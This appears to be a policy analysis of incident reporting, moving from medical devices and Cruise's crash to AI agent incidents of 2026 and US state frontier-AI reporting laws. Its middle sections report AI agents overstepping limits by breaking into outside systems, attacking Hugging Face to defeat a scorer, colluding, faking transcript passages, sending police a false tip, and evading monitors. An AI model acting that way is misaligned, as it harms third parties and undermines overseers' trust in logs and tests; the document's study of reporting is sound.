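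Copies of hospitals' reports would have helped only a little, because many people used these machines at home. Direct complaints from users would have given the FDA many accounts of black particles but no explanation. It might have learned more from the repairs. Manufacturers that correct devices already in use to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA in writing, and the inspector faulted Philips for not reporting the ventilator repairs of June 2018. If Philips had reported them, the FDA would have heard about the problem nearly three years earlier. A duty to report repairs is also easier to enforce than a duty to report worrying complaints, because replacing a part leaves orders, instructions and invoices, and the company can't easily argue that it didn't think the part mattered.

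People outside the official reporting chain also knew about the foam, including the supplier, the Philips company that ordered the repairs in Japan, and its technicians. A regulator that invited reports from suppliers and repair staff would have had several more chances to hear about it.

Reports rose sharply after Philips publicly disclosed the problem. The FDA received more than 116,000 between April 2021 and September 2023, including 561 that mentioned deaths. More than 48,000 of the total arrived in three months of 2022. Philips (2022) attributed the initial increase to its public statements and the recall notice, which is plausible. Like incident reports generally, these do not prove that the device caused the harm.

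It remains unclear how dangerous the foam was. Philips said tests after the recall showed that chemicals released by its main CPAP machines were within safety limits. Three experts who reviewed test results for ProPublica disagreed, noting that the foam had repeatedly tested positive for causing genetic mutations. Philips (2026) says further tests requested by the FDA confirmed its earlier findings, and that tests on ventilators continue. But the company's duty to report did not depend on proof of harm. A regulator that learns of a possible problem early can order such tests while fewer people are using the product.

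### Cruise: a prompt account with the worst part missing

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then hit her too, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

By the following morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Luu's notes on a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise met officials that day. Most of what is known about those meetings comes from the review. When Cruise released the findings, it said the firm had interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined over 200,000 documents.

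| Audience | What Cruise said or wrote | What Cruise showed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and other officials, 3 October | Did not mention the dragging | A 45-second video that included it, but connection problems interfered in three meetings |
| Regulators, over the following weeks | | The full video, sent to them afterwards |
| Journalists | Emphasised the human driver who had hit the pedestrian first | An incomplete video |
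| Federal road safety regulator | A crash report that lacked necessary details | |

Cruise's staff had planned to let the "video speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions. But officials who could not see the dragging clearly and had not heard of it did not know to ask about it. They saw a clear and complete version of the video more than a week after the first meetings, according to Gizmodo.

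Regulators alleged that Cruise had withheld important details. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, found that the evidence did not establish that the company intended to mislead regulators in the meetings. But it criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure, as Fortune (2024) reported. The attempts to play the whole video support the more charitable view of the meetings. However, a poor connection cannot explain why journalists were given an incomplete video or why the written report had gaps. The firm also concluded that Cruise had been fixated on shifting blame to the human driver.

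That emphasis was accurate as far as it went, since the other driver did hit the pedestrian first, but the experiments on first accounts suggest it was likely to mislead. An official who believed the human driver had caused the injuries would have had little reason to study what the taxi did after it stopped.

A shorter deadline would not have helped, because Cruise spoke to officials within a day. The missing facts were in a recording that Cruise already had. A rule could require a company to hand over the complete recording with its first notice, so that officials can watch it on their own equipment before hearing the company's explanation. The rule could also require a plain statement of everything the car did before, during and after the crash. Witnesses could help check the company's account, but they may not know why a driverless car moved.

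The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, has a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. This is an extreme form of maker-first reporting, because the company owns the car, the sensors and the recording. In many crashes it may be the only party that knows what the software did.

Almost a year after the crash, Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report it fully (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Under its consent order with NHTSA, Cruise stated that it had reviewed all its earlier reports in good faith. It amended four that lacked necessary details about what the automated driving system had done. These four reports suggest that the omission was not a single lapse under pressure. NHTSA still relied on Cruise to check its own reports, even though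 the company had just left out an essential fact. The agency could have compared a sample of the reports with the original recordings.

The fine was small compared with the other consequences. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit, and the company then took its cars off the road nationwide. General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 staff, according to Fortune (2024). An agency that can withdraw permission to operate can therefore punish a misleading account much more severely than one that can only impose a fine of this size.

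### Where the news stopped

Several of the chains failed at more than one point, so the table sorts the failures and not the cases.

| Case | Not noticed | Not passed on | Passed on late | Passed on with a misleading account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcellators | Surgeons saw a rare cancer and not a device injury | Hospitals sent at most five of 285 reports | Most reports followed the publicity | None documented |
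| Duodenoscopes | A single infection has many possible sources | Some hospitals sent no required reports | Unclear | None documented |
| Philips | Some users cleaned out the particles and carried on | Philips kept most complaints | It filed many old complaints only after the FDA became involved | Its 2018 evaluation, which stayed inside the company, assumed healthy lungs |
| Cruise | Not a problem | Not a problem | Officials saw the full video over a week later | Cruise did not mention the dragging |

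Sending the regulator a copy of each hospital report would mainly address failures in the third column, and only where a hospital had written a report. It would have made the most difference in the duodenoscope case. A report triggered by the repairs would have been more useful in the Philips case, as would the complete recording in the Cruise case. The morcellator case required a system that tracked patients after surgery.

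These cases cannot show how often each failure happens, because people investigate reporting chains that have failed badly and don't commission long reviews of faults that were reported on time. Most manufacturers' device reports reach the FDA on time. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The 17 complaints about ventilator foam that Philips examined in 2018 look ominous now, but a large manufacturer must see many small clusters of complaints that come to nothing. A fair test would compare the foam complaints with those clusters.

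Successful cases are much harder to document, but the FDA's inspection of Philips includes one in which the manufacturer acted quickly. In 2021 a supplier sent the wrong foam for a newer ventilator, the Trilogy Evo, and the suspect batch reached the production line on 15 April. Philips opened a corrective action with the supplier on 28 June. A test report of 9 August recorded that affected ventilators had failed an emissions test, and 37 days later, on 15 September, Philips approved a correction and removal of the devices. With the older machines, Philips had taken five years after the first worrying test to tell the FDA.

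Both times, Philips had the advantages of access to the product, a laboratory and a supplier it could question. By 2021 it was also conducting a worldwide recall, and an FDA investigator had been inspecting the plant since 26 August. Philips therefore had good reason to expect the FDA to find out anyway, which favours reporting in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

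## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who knew and when

Cruise had the recording of its taxi's crash, so officials depended on the company to learn what the taxi had done. AI companies keep similar records of their agents, AI systems that can browse websites, run commands and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered computer systems without permission, and some of Anthropic's submitted forms to government websites that they should have left alone. Most of these incidents happened during training or testing, often without the safeguards built into the models' public versions.

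A developer can learn of such an incident from its logs, if it searches them. The owner of the affected system may notice something independently, and an authority can hear from either. But no authority could count on a report, because the law probably didn't require one in most of these cases.

The table lists the incidents roughly in order. A dash means that the published accounts discussed below give no date.

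| Incident | Event | Developer finds it | Affected party knows | Authority hears | Public hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter outside systems during Anthropic's tests | January, and from April | 24 July (three cases), August (one) | From 27 July | — | 30 July and 9 September |
| Suspicious activity on RubyGems, which researchers attribute to OpenAI agents | May | OpenAI still investigating in mid-September | May | — | September (the link to OpenAI) |
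| Claude files visa applications on a real government site | May and August | — | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the agency), about 19 September (prime minister's office) | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–12 July | — | By 16 July | — | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
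| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | Early October | 9 October |
| Claude acts without authorisation in a UK government test | — | — | — | The government ran the test | 4 August |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | — | — | — | — | Nearly two months later |

### Hugging Face and RubyGems

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that it had detected a serious break-in carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents responsible were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks and had meant to keep them off the internet.

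After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI had less to gain from staying silent, because investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, though OpenAI may have been about to announce the incident anyway.

The maintainers of RubyGems, which hosts shared code for the Ruby programming language, waited much longer for an explanation. In May they stopped accepting new accounts because of what looked like malicious activity. According to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, outside researchers concluded in September that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and OpenAI began looking into the claim.

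If the researchers are right, the maintainers knew what had happened for about four months before they learned who had done it. Any report they sent to the authorities in May would have described an ordinary cyberattack and would probably have gone to cybercrime officials. An agency that counted AI incidents would have missed this one even if every victim had reported promptly.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was reviewing billions of past agent runs, and by 12 August it had found the Australian incident. Only someone with access to OpenAI's logs can tell whether that review missed the RubyGems activity, OpenAI had found it but not yet said so, or the researchers are mistaken.

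### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Early summaries of the Hugging Face attack described it as cheating. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents had broken in to get the answers to the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. They also listed what was still unknown, including what instructions the agents had received, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, and how long it had taken to detect the attack.

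OpenAI then let in outside investigators. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other.

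OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because of an error in the benchmark. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts too and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

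As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The two accounts of the motive suggest different remedies. An official who read only the early account might conclude that developers should store test answers more securely. The later account suggests a harder problem, which is that agents may tamper with the tests that developers and governments use to decide whether a model is safe. The early account could spread without anyone intending to mislead, since OpenAI was still investigating a month later. But people who learned that simpler account in July may keep relying on it, as the experiments on withdrawn explanations would predict.

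The investigation also raised doubts about the logs. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and they had successfully faked passages in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, all on a small scale. The best evidence of what happened in an AI agent incident may therefore be a record that the agents have tried to change.

### How independent the investigation was

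OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI handled the attack. The investigators therefore could not answer the questions that matter most for reporting, such as who at OpenAI knew about the attack, when they knew, and whom they told.

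OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who can enter only by invitation has a reason to soften criticism of the company. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and the report contradicts the simple early account of the motive, so it is not simply company publicity. Air accident investigators would not face the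 same pressure, because they don't need an airline's permission.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. When they noted in a draft of their report that the transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set, though a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

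OpenAI published its own technical report in the same week (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). The investigators had not seen it and did not check its claims. Different people wrote the two reports, but both relied on OpenAI's logs. In capture-recapture terms, the investigators' report is closer to a careful copy of OpenAI's list than to an independent list. It can correct OpenAI's interpretation of the logs but can't reveal much that OpenAI failed to record, whereas Hugging Face's own records could.

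According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has since said that a thorough investigation should let investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

### Australia's Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health care system. In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then entered the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

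The sequence of events is unusually well documented because a senator asked for the government's correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament in November. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian time, except the last.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
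| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Agency confirms that the website has a flaw | 15 September | 4 |
| Prime minister's office and national cyber security officials hear | About 19 September | 4 |
| Prime minister tells the public in New York | 23 September | 4 |

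The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the event to 18 June, the US date when it happened. Counting from then to 10 September gives 84 days, but using the Australian date gives 83.

OpenAI therefore accounted for 83 of the 96 days before the public heard about the incident. For up to 54 of those 83 days, it did not know what its agent had done. Services Australia seems to have learned of the agent's intrusion into its website only from OpenAI's email.

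The next 29 days are harder to excuse. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it wanted to finish its internal investigation first, and that it has since admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. American device manufacturers get their 30 days for much the same purpose.

In this case the extra time did not even produce an accurate account. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. Less than three weeks later, in the apology quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), the company still had no evidence that the model had accessed medical records, but it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned this after sending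 the email, but an agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to change its passwords.

The email said that the model had read "portions of internal program files" and created "a small test file". The apology said more bluntly that the model had run commands, retrieved internal files and written files. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents' activity had affected the websites of three other Australian agencies.

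### From a public inbox to the prime minister

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia provides for members of the public who spot security flaws. Much like a researcher telling a vendor about a flaw, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But the email also made clear that OpenAI's own model had already exploited the flaw.

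This framing probably affected the agency's response. Staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They treated it as a tip about a flaw and began checking whether the flaw existed. On 14 September, the agency's head of information security told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". The agency would surely have responded faster to an email headed "our AI agent broke into your website in June" and sent to a named official.

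Services Australia did well to begin repairing and strengthening the website by 14 September, before it had finished confirming the flaw. It was also sensible to check an unexpected email before alarming the prime minister. But the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until about four days after the agency had confirmed the flaw. Those bodies were better placed than Services Australia to ask whether OpenAI's agents had visited other agencies, and the agents had done so.

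A company's report can therefore stall inside a government much as the FAA's near-miss reports did. A single known address for AI incidents, where someone checks for reports every day and forwards them to the relevant agencies, might have saved a week. A shorter deadline for OpenAI would not have fixed the delay inside the government.

The correspondence also shows that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. The public learned of the breach only when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it while attending the United Nations General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

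Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and called the way it had done so unacceptable. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, also quotes OpenAI's first response, that it had notified the organisations and was providing technical information. This was true but omitted how long the company had waited. The AI Incident Database's summary likewise records that OpenAI notified the government, without mentioning the delay.

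OpenAI apologised a few days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it wrote that it "should have handled our response better" and called the breach a new kind of cyber incident. It promised to support the affected agencies, pay for stronger cyber defences and set up an Australian task force. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat. By then Albanese had softened, saying the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

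OpenAI's apology was fuller than most company statements in the earlier cases. Philips, for example, maintained that it had no duty to report most of the complaints about its foam. But OpenAI apologised only after a prime minister had complained to the world's press, so the apology is weak evidence of how the company would behave without public scrutiny.

### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

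Anthropic searched its logs because of what had happened at OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside partner had built the tests, which were connected to the internet by mistake, although Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access.

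Anthropic notified its partner and contacted the three organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. That is much faster than OpenAI's 29 days, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations straight away, and neither had detected anything.

Anthropic said in a follow-up report on 9 September that its first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which it found in August while preparing material for METR to review. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search from 141,006 test runs to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude itself reviewed them. The wider search found no more incidents of similar severity.

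Preparing for an outside review can make a company's incident count more accurate, because someone has to gather the records and may find that some are missing. The fourth incident might otherwise have stayed hidden, since it had already gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic's explanation also changed between July and September:

| | July report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their makers intend) | Misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness |
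| Why the models attacked real systems | They believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were part of a simulation | They tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real |
| Most serious effect on one company's data | A model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Number of incidents | Three | Four |

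The July explanation suited Anthropic, because a faulty connection is easier to fix than a reckless model. But a sceptical reader could have drawn a harsher conclusion from other facts in the report, including that one model had recognised that its target was a real company and continued anyway. Officials could not have drawn a harsher conclusion from Cruise's account, because Cruise never mentioned the worst part of the incident.

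Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. It says it rushed its preliminary analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The comparison with OpenAI still favours Anthropic, which published a partly wrong account early and corrected it 41 days later, while OpenAI waited 29 days and still sent an email that it later had to contradict. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a fast first notice followed by a fuller report, as in the EU's rule for software, sacrifices less accuracy than companies may fear.

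Anthropic could not correct its account from the logs alone. It reran Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried it most, from various points in the original transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to recognise a real system.

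Neither the victims nor an authority could have run those experiments without access to the model. A transcript in which the model repeatedly calls its surroundings a simulation looks reassuring until someone tests whether that belief affected its behavior. Anthropic found that one of its new automated monitors would have missed the incident because it would have wrongly concluded from the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring.

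### A government that ran the test itself

One case reversed the usual order. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection was not to blame this time.

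Here a government body had first-hand evidence and did not need to wait for a developer to search its logs or decide what to say. The case also made it harder to treat Anthropic's other incidents as purely operational failures, although a model may behave differently when it knows it has internet access. Government testing can give an authority an independent example against which to judge a company's explanation, but it can't replace developers' reports, since most agents run inside companies.

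### Visa forms and a false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on less serious behaviour. It sorted the cases into four categories, including "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, saying that they had asked it not to and that naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each American government agency concerned and briefed the White House.

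Other sources explained what that category meant. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) names the State Department as one of the recipients. A model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department said that nobody had compromised its systems.

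One of the applications dated from May and the other 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and officials had processed none of them when Anthropic discovered the problem. The May application was trivial in itself, but if someone had noticed it and corrected the test, the other 19 might never have followed. The State Department was unlikely to notice, since a single incomplete application presumably looks like one that a person abandoned halfway.

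In the police case, a Claude model was running a test that involved interacting with randomly chosen websites, according to Anthropic's account as police relayed it in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The model reached a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders and sent them a made-up tip. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I may have information regarding this case."

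*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the tip to 18 July, citing a local television station, and adds that it does not seem to have diverted police resources. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

The police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report the tip. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and Anthropic then took perhaps a week or two to notify the police. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware would therefore not have reduced most of the delay. The same is true of the Australian case, where 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI is known to have documented the breach.

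Without the police's own statement, the public might have missed how odd the incident was. "Submitting a sensitive form" accurately describes sending detectives an invented lead in a murder case, much as "malfunction" can accurately label a device report that mentions a patient's death. Anthropic had a fair reason to be vague, because the organisations had asked it not to name them. But an outsider who read only the company's version would have struggled to judge its claim that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

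Google gave the public even less information. Its Gemini model broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because the Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents without waiting for a reporter to ask. Google may have told the three companies before it told the public.

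### What one side's report would have told an authority

An authority that heard from only one side would have had a very different picture in each case.

| Incident | If only the affected party had reported | If only the developer had reported | What the developer's logs could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI's role, five days after the victim's announcement | How many agents took part, and why |
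| RubyGems | Suspicious activity in May | Nothing by mid-September | Whether the agents were OpenAI's |
| Medicare portal | Nothing | An 83-day-old intrusion, with no mention of stolen credentials | The agent's task and its failed attempt on another agency |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Nothing from at least two of the victims | A faulty test that misled the models | Which models recognised that their targets were real |
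| Police tip | A worthless message from a stranger | A false tip, more than two months late | That an AI wrote it, and during what test |

Direct reporting by victims would have been far less useful here than in medicine. A patient usually knows about an injury, even if nobody connects it with the pump, but the owner of a website may not know that an agent has been inside it. Only the first two of the table's five rows involve a victim known to have noticed something wrong. In the other three, authorities depended entirely on the developer to look for a problem.

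The developer's report is not enough by itself. Services Australia and Hugging Face could each examine their own servers for signs of what an agent had read or changed. Those records would help check the developer's claims, particularly when agents may have altered their transcripts. In the Australian case, OpenAI offered supporting evidence in its first email. If it had attached the relevant part of the log, the agency might have discovered the missing credentials before OpenAI did.

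Complete logs would help less than the complete recording did in the Cruise case. Officials can watch a 45-second video, but even specialists at METR could not read 1,300 transcripts without help. An authority would need a short, plain statement of what the agent did, and access to the full record so it could check the parts that mattered.

Victims and developers noticed worryingly few of the same incidents. The Hugging Face incident is the only one in the table that both sides are known to have recognised independently, or at least to have disclosed within days of each other. In capture-recapture analysis, a small overlap between two lists suggests that many more incidents appear on neither. The numbers here are far too small for an estimate, and the overlap may also be low because the two sides are good at noticing different kinds of incident. Still, it would be surprising if the table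 included every incident.

The run of disclosures from July to October also does not show that agents became more dangerous over those months. Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement, and one it found dated from January. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records. Better searching would have produced a burst of reports even if agents had misbehaved at a constant rate, just as the FAA's new procedure raised its count of near misses in 1985.

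For the same reason, the number of incidents is a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic appears most often in the table of dates, but it also searched about 481 million transcripts and published what it found, including cases it considered minor. A developer that never searched its logs might have nothing to disclose. Before drawing conclusions from these counts, a regulator would need to know how many transcripts each company searched, what it searched for, and which cases it left out as too minor to report.

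## What frontier AI reporting laws require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed most of the AI agent incidents of 2026 without a clear legal duty to do so. Reporting laws were still new. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports about general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. Three American states have since passed reporting laws, and California's is already in force. New York's governor signed the final version of that state's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

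These laws mostly set up maker-first reporting, in which the company that developed the model decides whether an event is reportable and writes the report. The three states also let the public report directly, but the definition of a reportable incident makes that channel hard to use.

### Three states and their deadlines

The state laws apply to "frontier developers", which train the largest AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to.

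The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
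| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First annual summary of incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
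| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The 24-hour report goes to an authority appropriate to the emergency, such as the police, which may not be the office that collects AI incident reports. This makes sense because a financial regulator can't stop an attack on a hospital. The 24-hour rule applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and most kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has already been harmed. A developer that foresees a first injury may therefore have no duty under these laws to warn anyone.

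Each deadline starts only once the developer knows something about an incident, and none of the laws sets a date by which it must search its logs. OpenAI had documented its agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August. If the intrusion had been reportable in these states, a report would have been due by about 15 August under the 72-hour rule and 27 August under California's. Both dates are earlier than the email OpenAI sent on 10 September. But neither deadline would have helped OpenAI find out sooner what its agent had done, and the report would have gone to an American state office, not to the Australian agency.

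### What a report contains

The three states specify almost the same contents for a report:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of the model, which Illinois includes in its reporting form but not in its list of what a developer must disclose

This is much less than an American device manufacturer has to supply. The list does not include a log, an account of the cause, a description of what the developer has done to prevent a repeat, or the date the developer learned of the incident. Since the deadlines run from that date, an office that received only the required items could not tell whether a report was late. Researchers could measure late device reports only because manufacturers give the FDA the date they heard of each event. The state offices could ask for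 this date on their forms.

A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, but none of the three laws requires it to. This matters because first accounts of AI incidents have been unreliable. Anthropic changed its explanation of its models' break-ins within six weeks, and OpenAI had to correct what it had told the Australian government about credentials. Under the state laws, a developer in the same position could leave its first explanation uncorrected.

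The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This may deter an outright lie in a report, but it is less likely to catch an omission like Cruise's, when the company told officials about a crash but not that its car had dragged the pedestrian. New York is best able to close this gap because its office can write rules and may consider requiring more information after an incident.

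The laws also give developers little reward for reporting. They keep reports out of public records but contain no safe harbour that reduces other penalties. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, if the chance of discovery were 10%, California's maximum fine of $1 million would add only $100,000 to the average cost of staying silent. For a company with revenues above $500 million, bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably matter far more.

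### Who can read the reports

Officials in all three states may pass incident reports to other parts of government. California and Illinois tell them to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before doing so. New York leaves this to its office's discretion and tells it to consider sending reports to the state attorney general.

Large developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of AI models. New York's office may share these summaries with other government bodies. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because the summaries may describe worrying behaviour that never becomes a reportable incident. They argue that the federal government will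 usually be better placed than a state agency to act on a threat to national security.

The public will get only anonymised totals. California's office must send its first annual report to the legislature and governor by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If that report shows no incidents, readers will not know whether developers had none, missed some or decided that what they found did not qualify.

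No provision on incident reports requires a developer or a state office to tell the victim. If OpenAI's agents did cause the suspicious activity on RubyGems, a report to California could have remained confidential while the site's maintainers still didn't know who was responsible.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena. An event meets the definition if it fits any one of four categories. For each category, the last column below gives a similar event that would fall outside it.

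| Category | Harm required | Similar event outside the category |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changing or stealing them | Death or bodily injury | Spies copy the weights, and nobody is hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | An agent's cyberattack does $900 million in damage |
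| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | An agent escapes from a test and breaks into a company |
| A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | An agent deceives a website's owner instead |

The catastrophic-risk category also requires that the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

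These thresholds produce odd results. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if one person breaks an arm, but probably does not have to if the model causes $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, unless the model also deceived the developer. American medical device manufacturers, by contrast, must report a single serious injury, and even a harmless malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again.

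Arnold and Llerena object that a government will already know about most events large enough to qualify. Fifty deaths would be on the news long before a 15-day deadline. A report could still help by revealing that an AI model was responsible, which the victims of a cyberattack may not know. But a regulator has the most to gain from reports of near misses, and only the deception category can include them.

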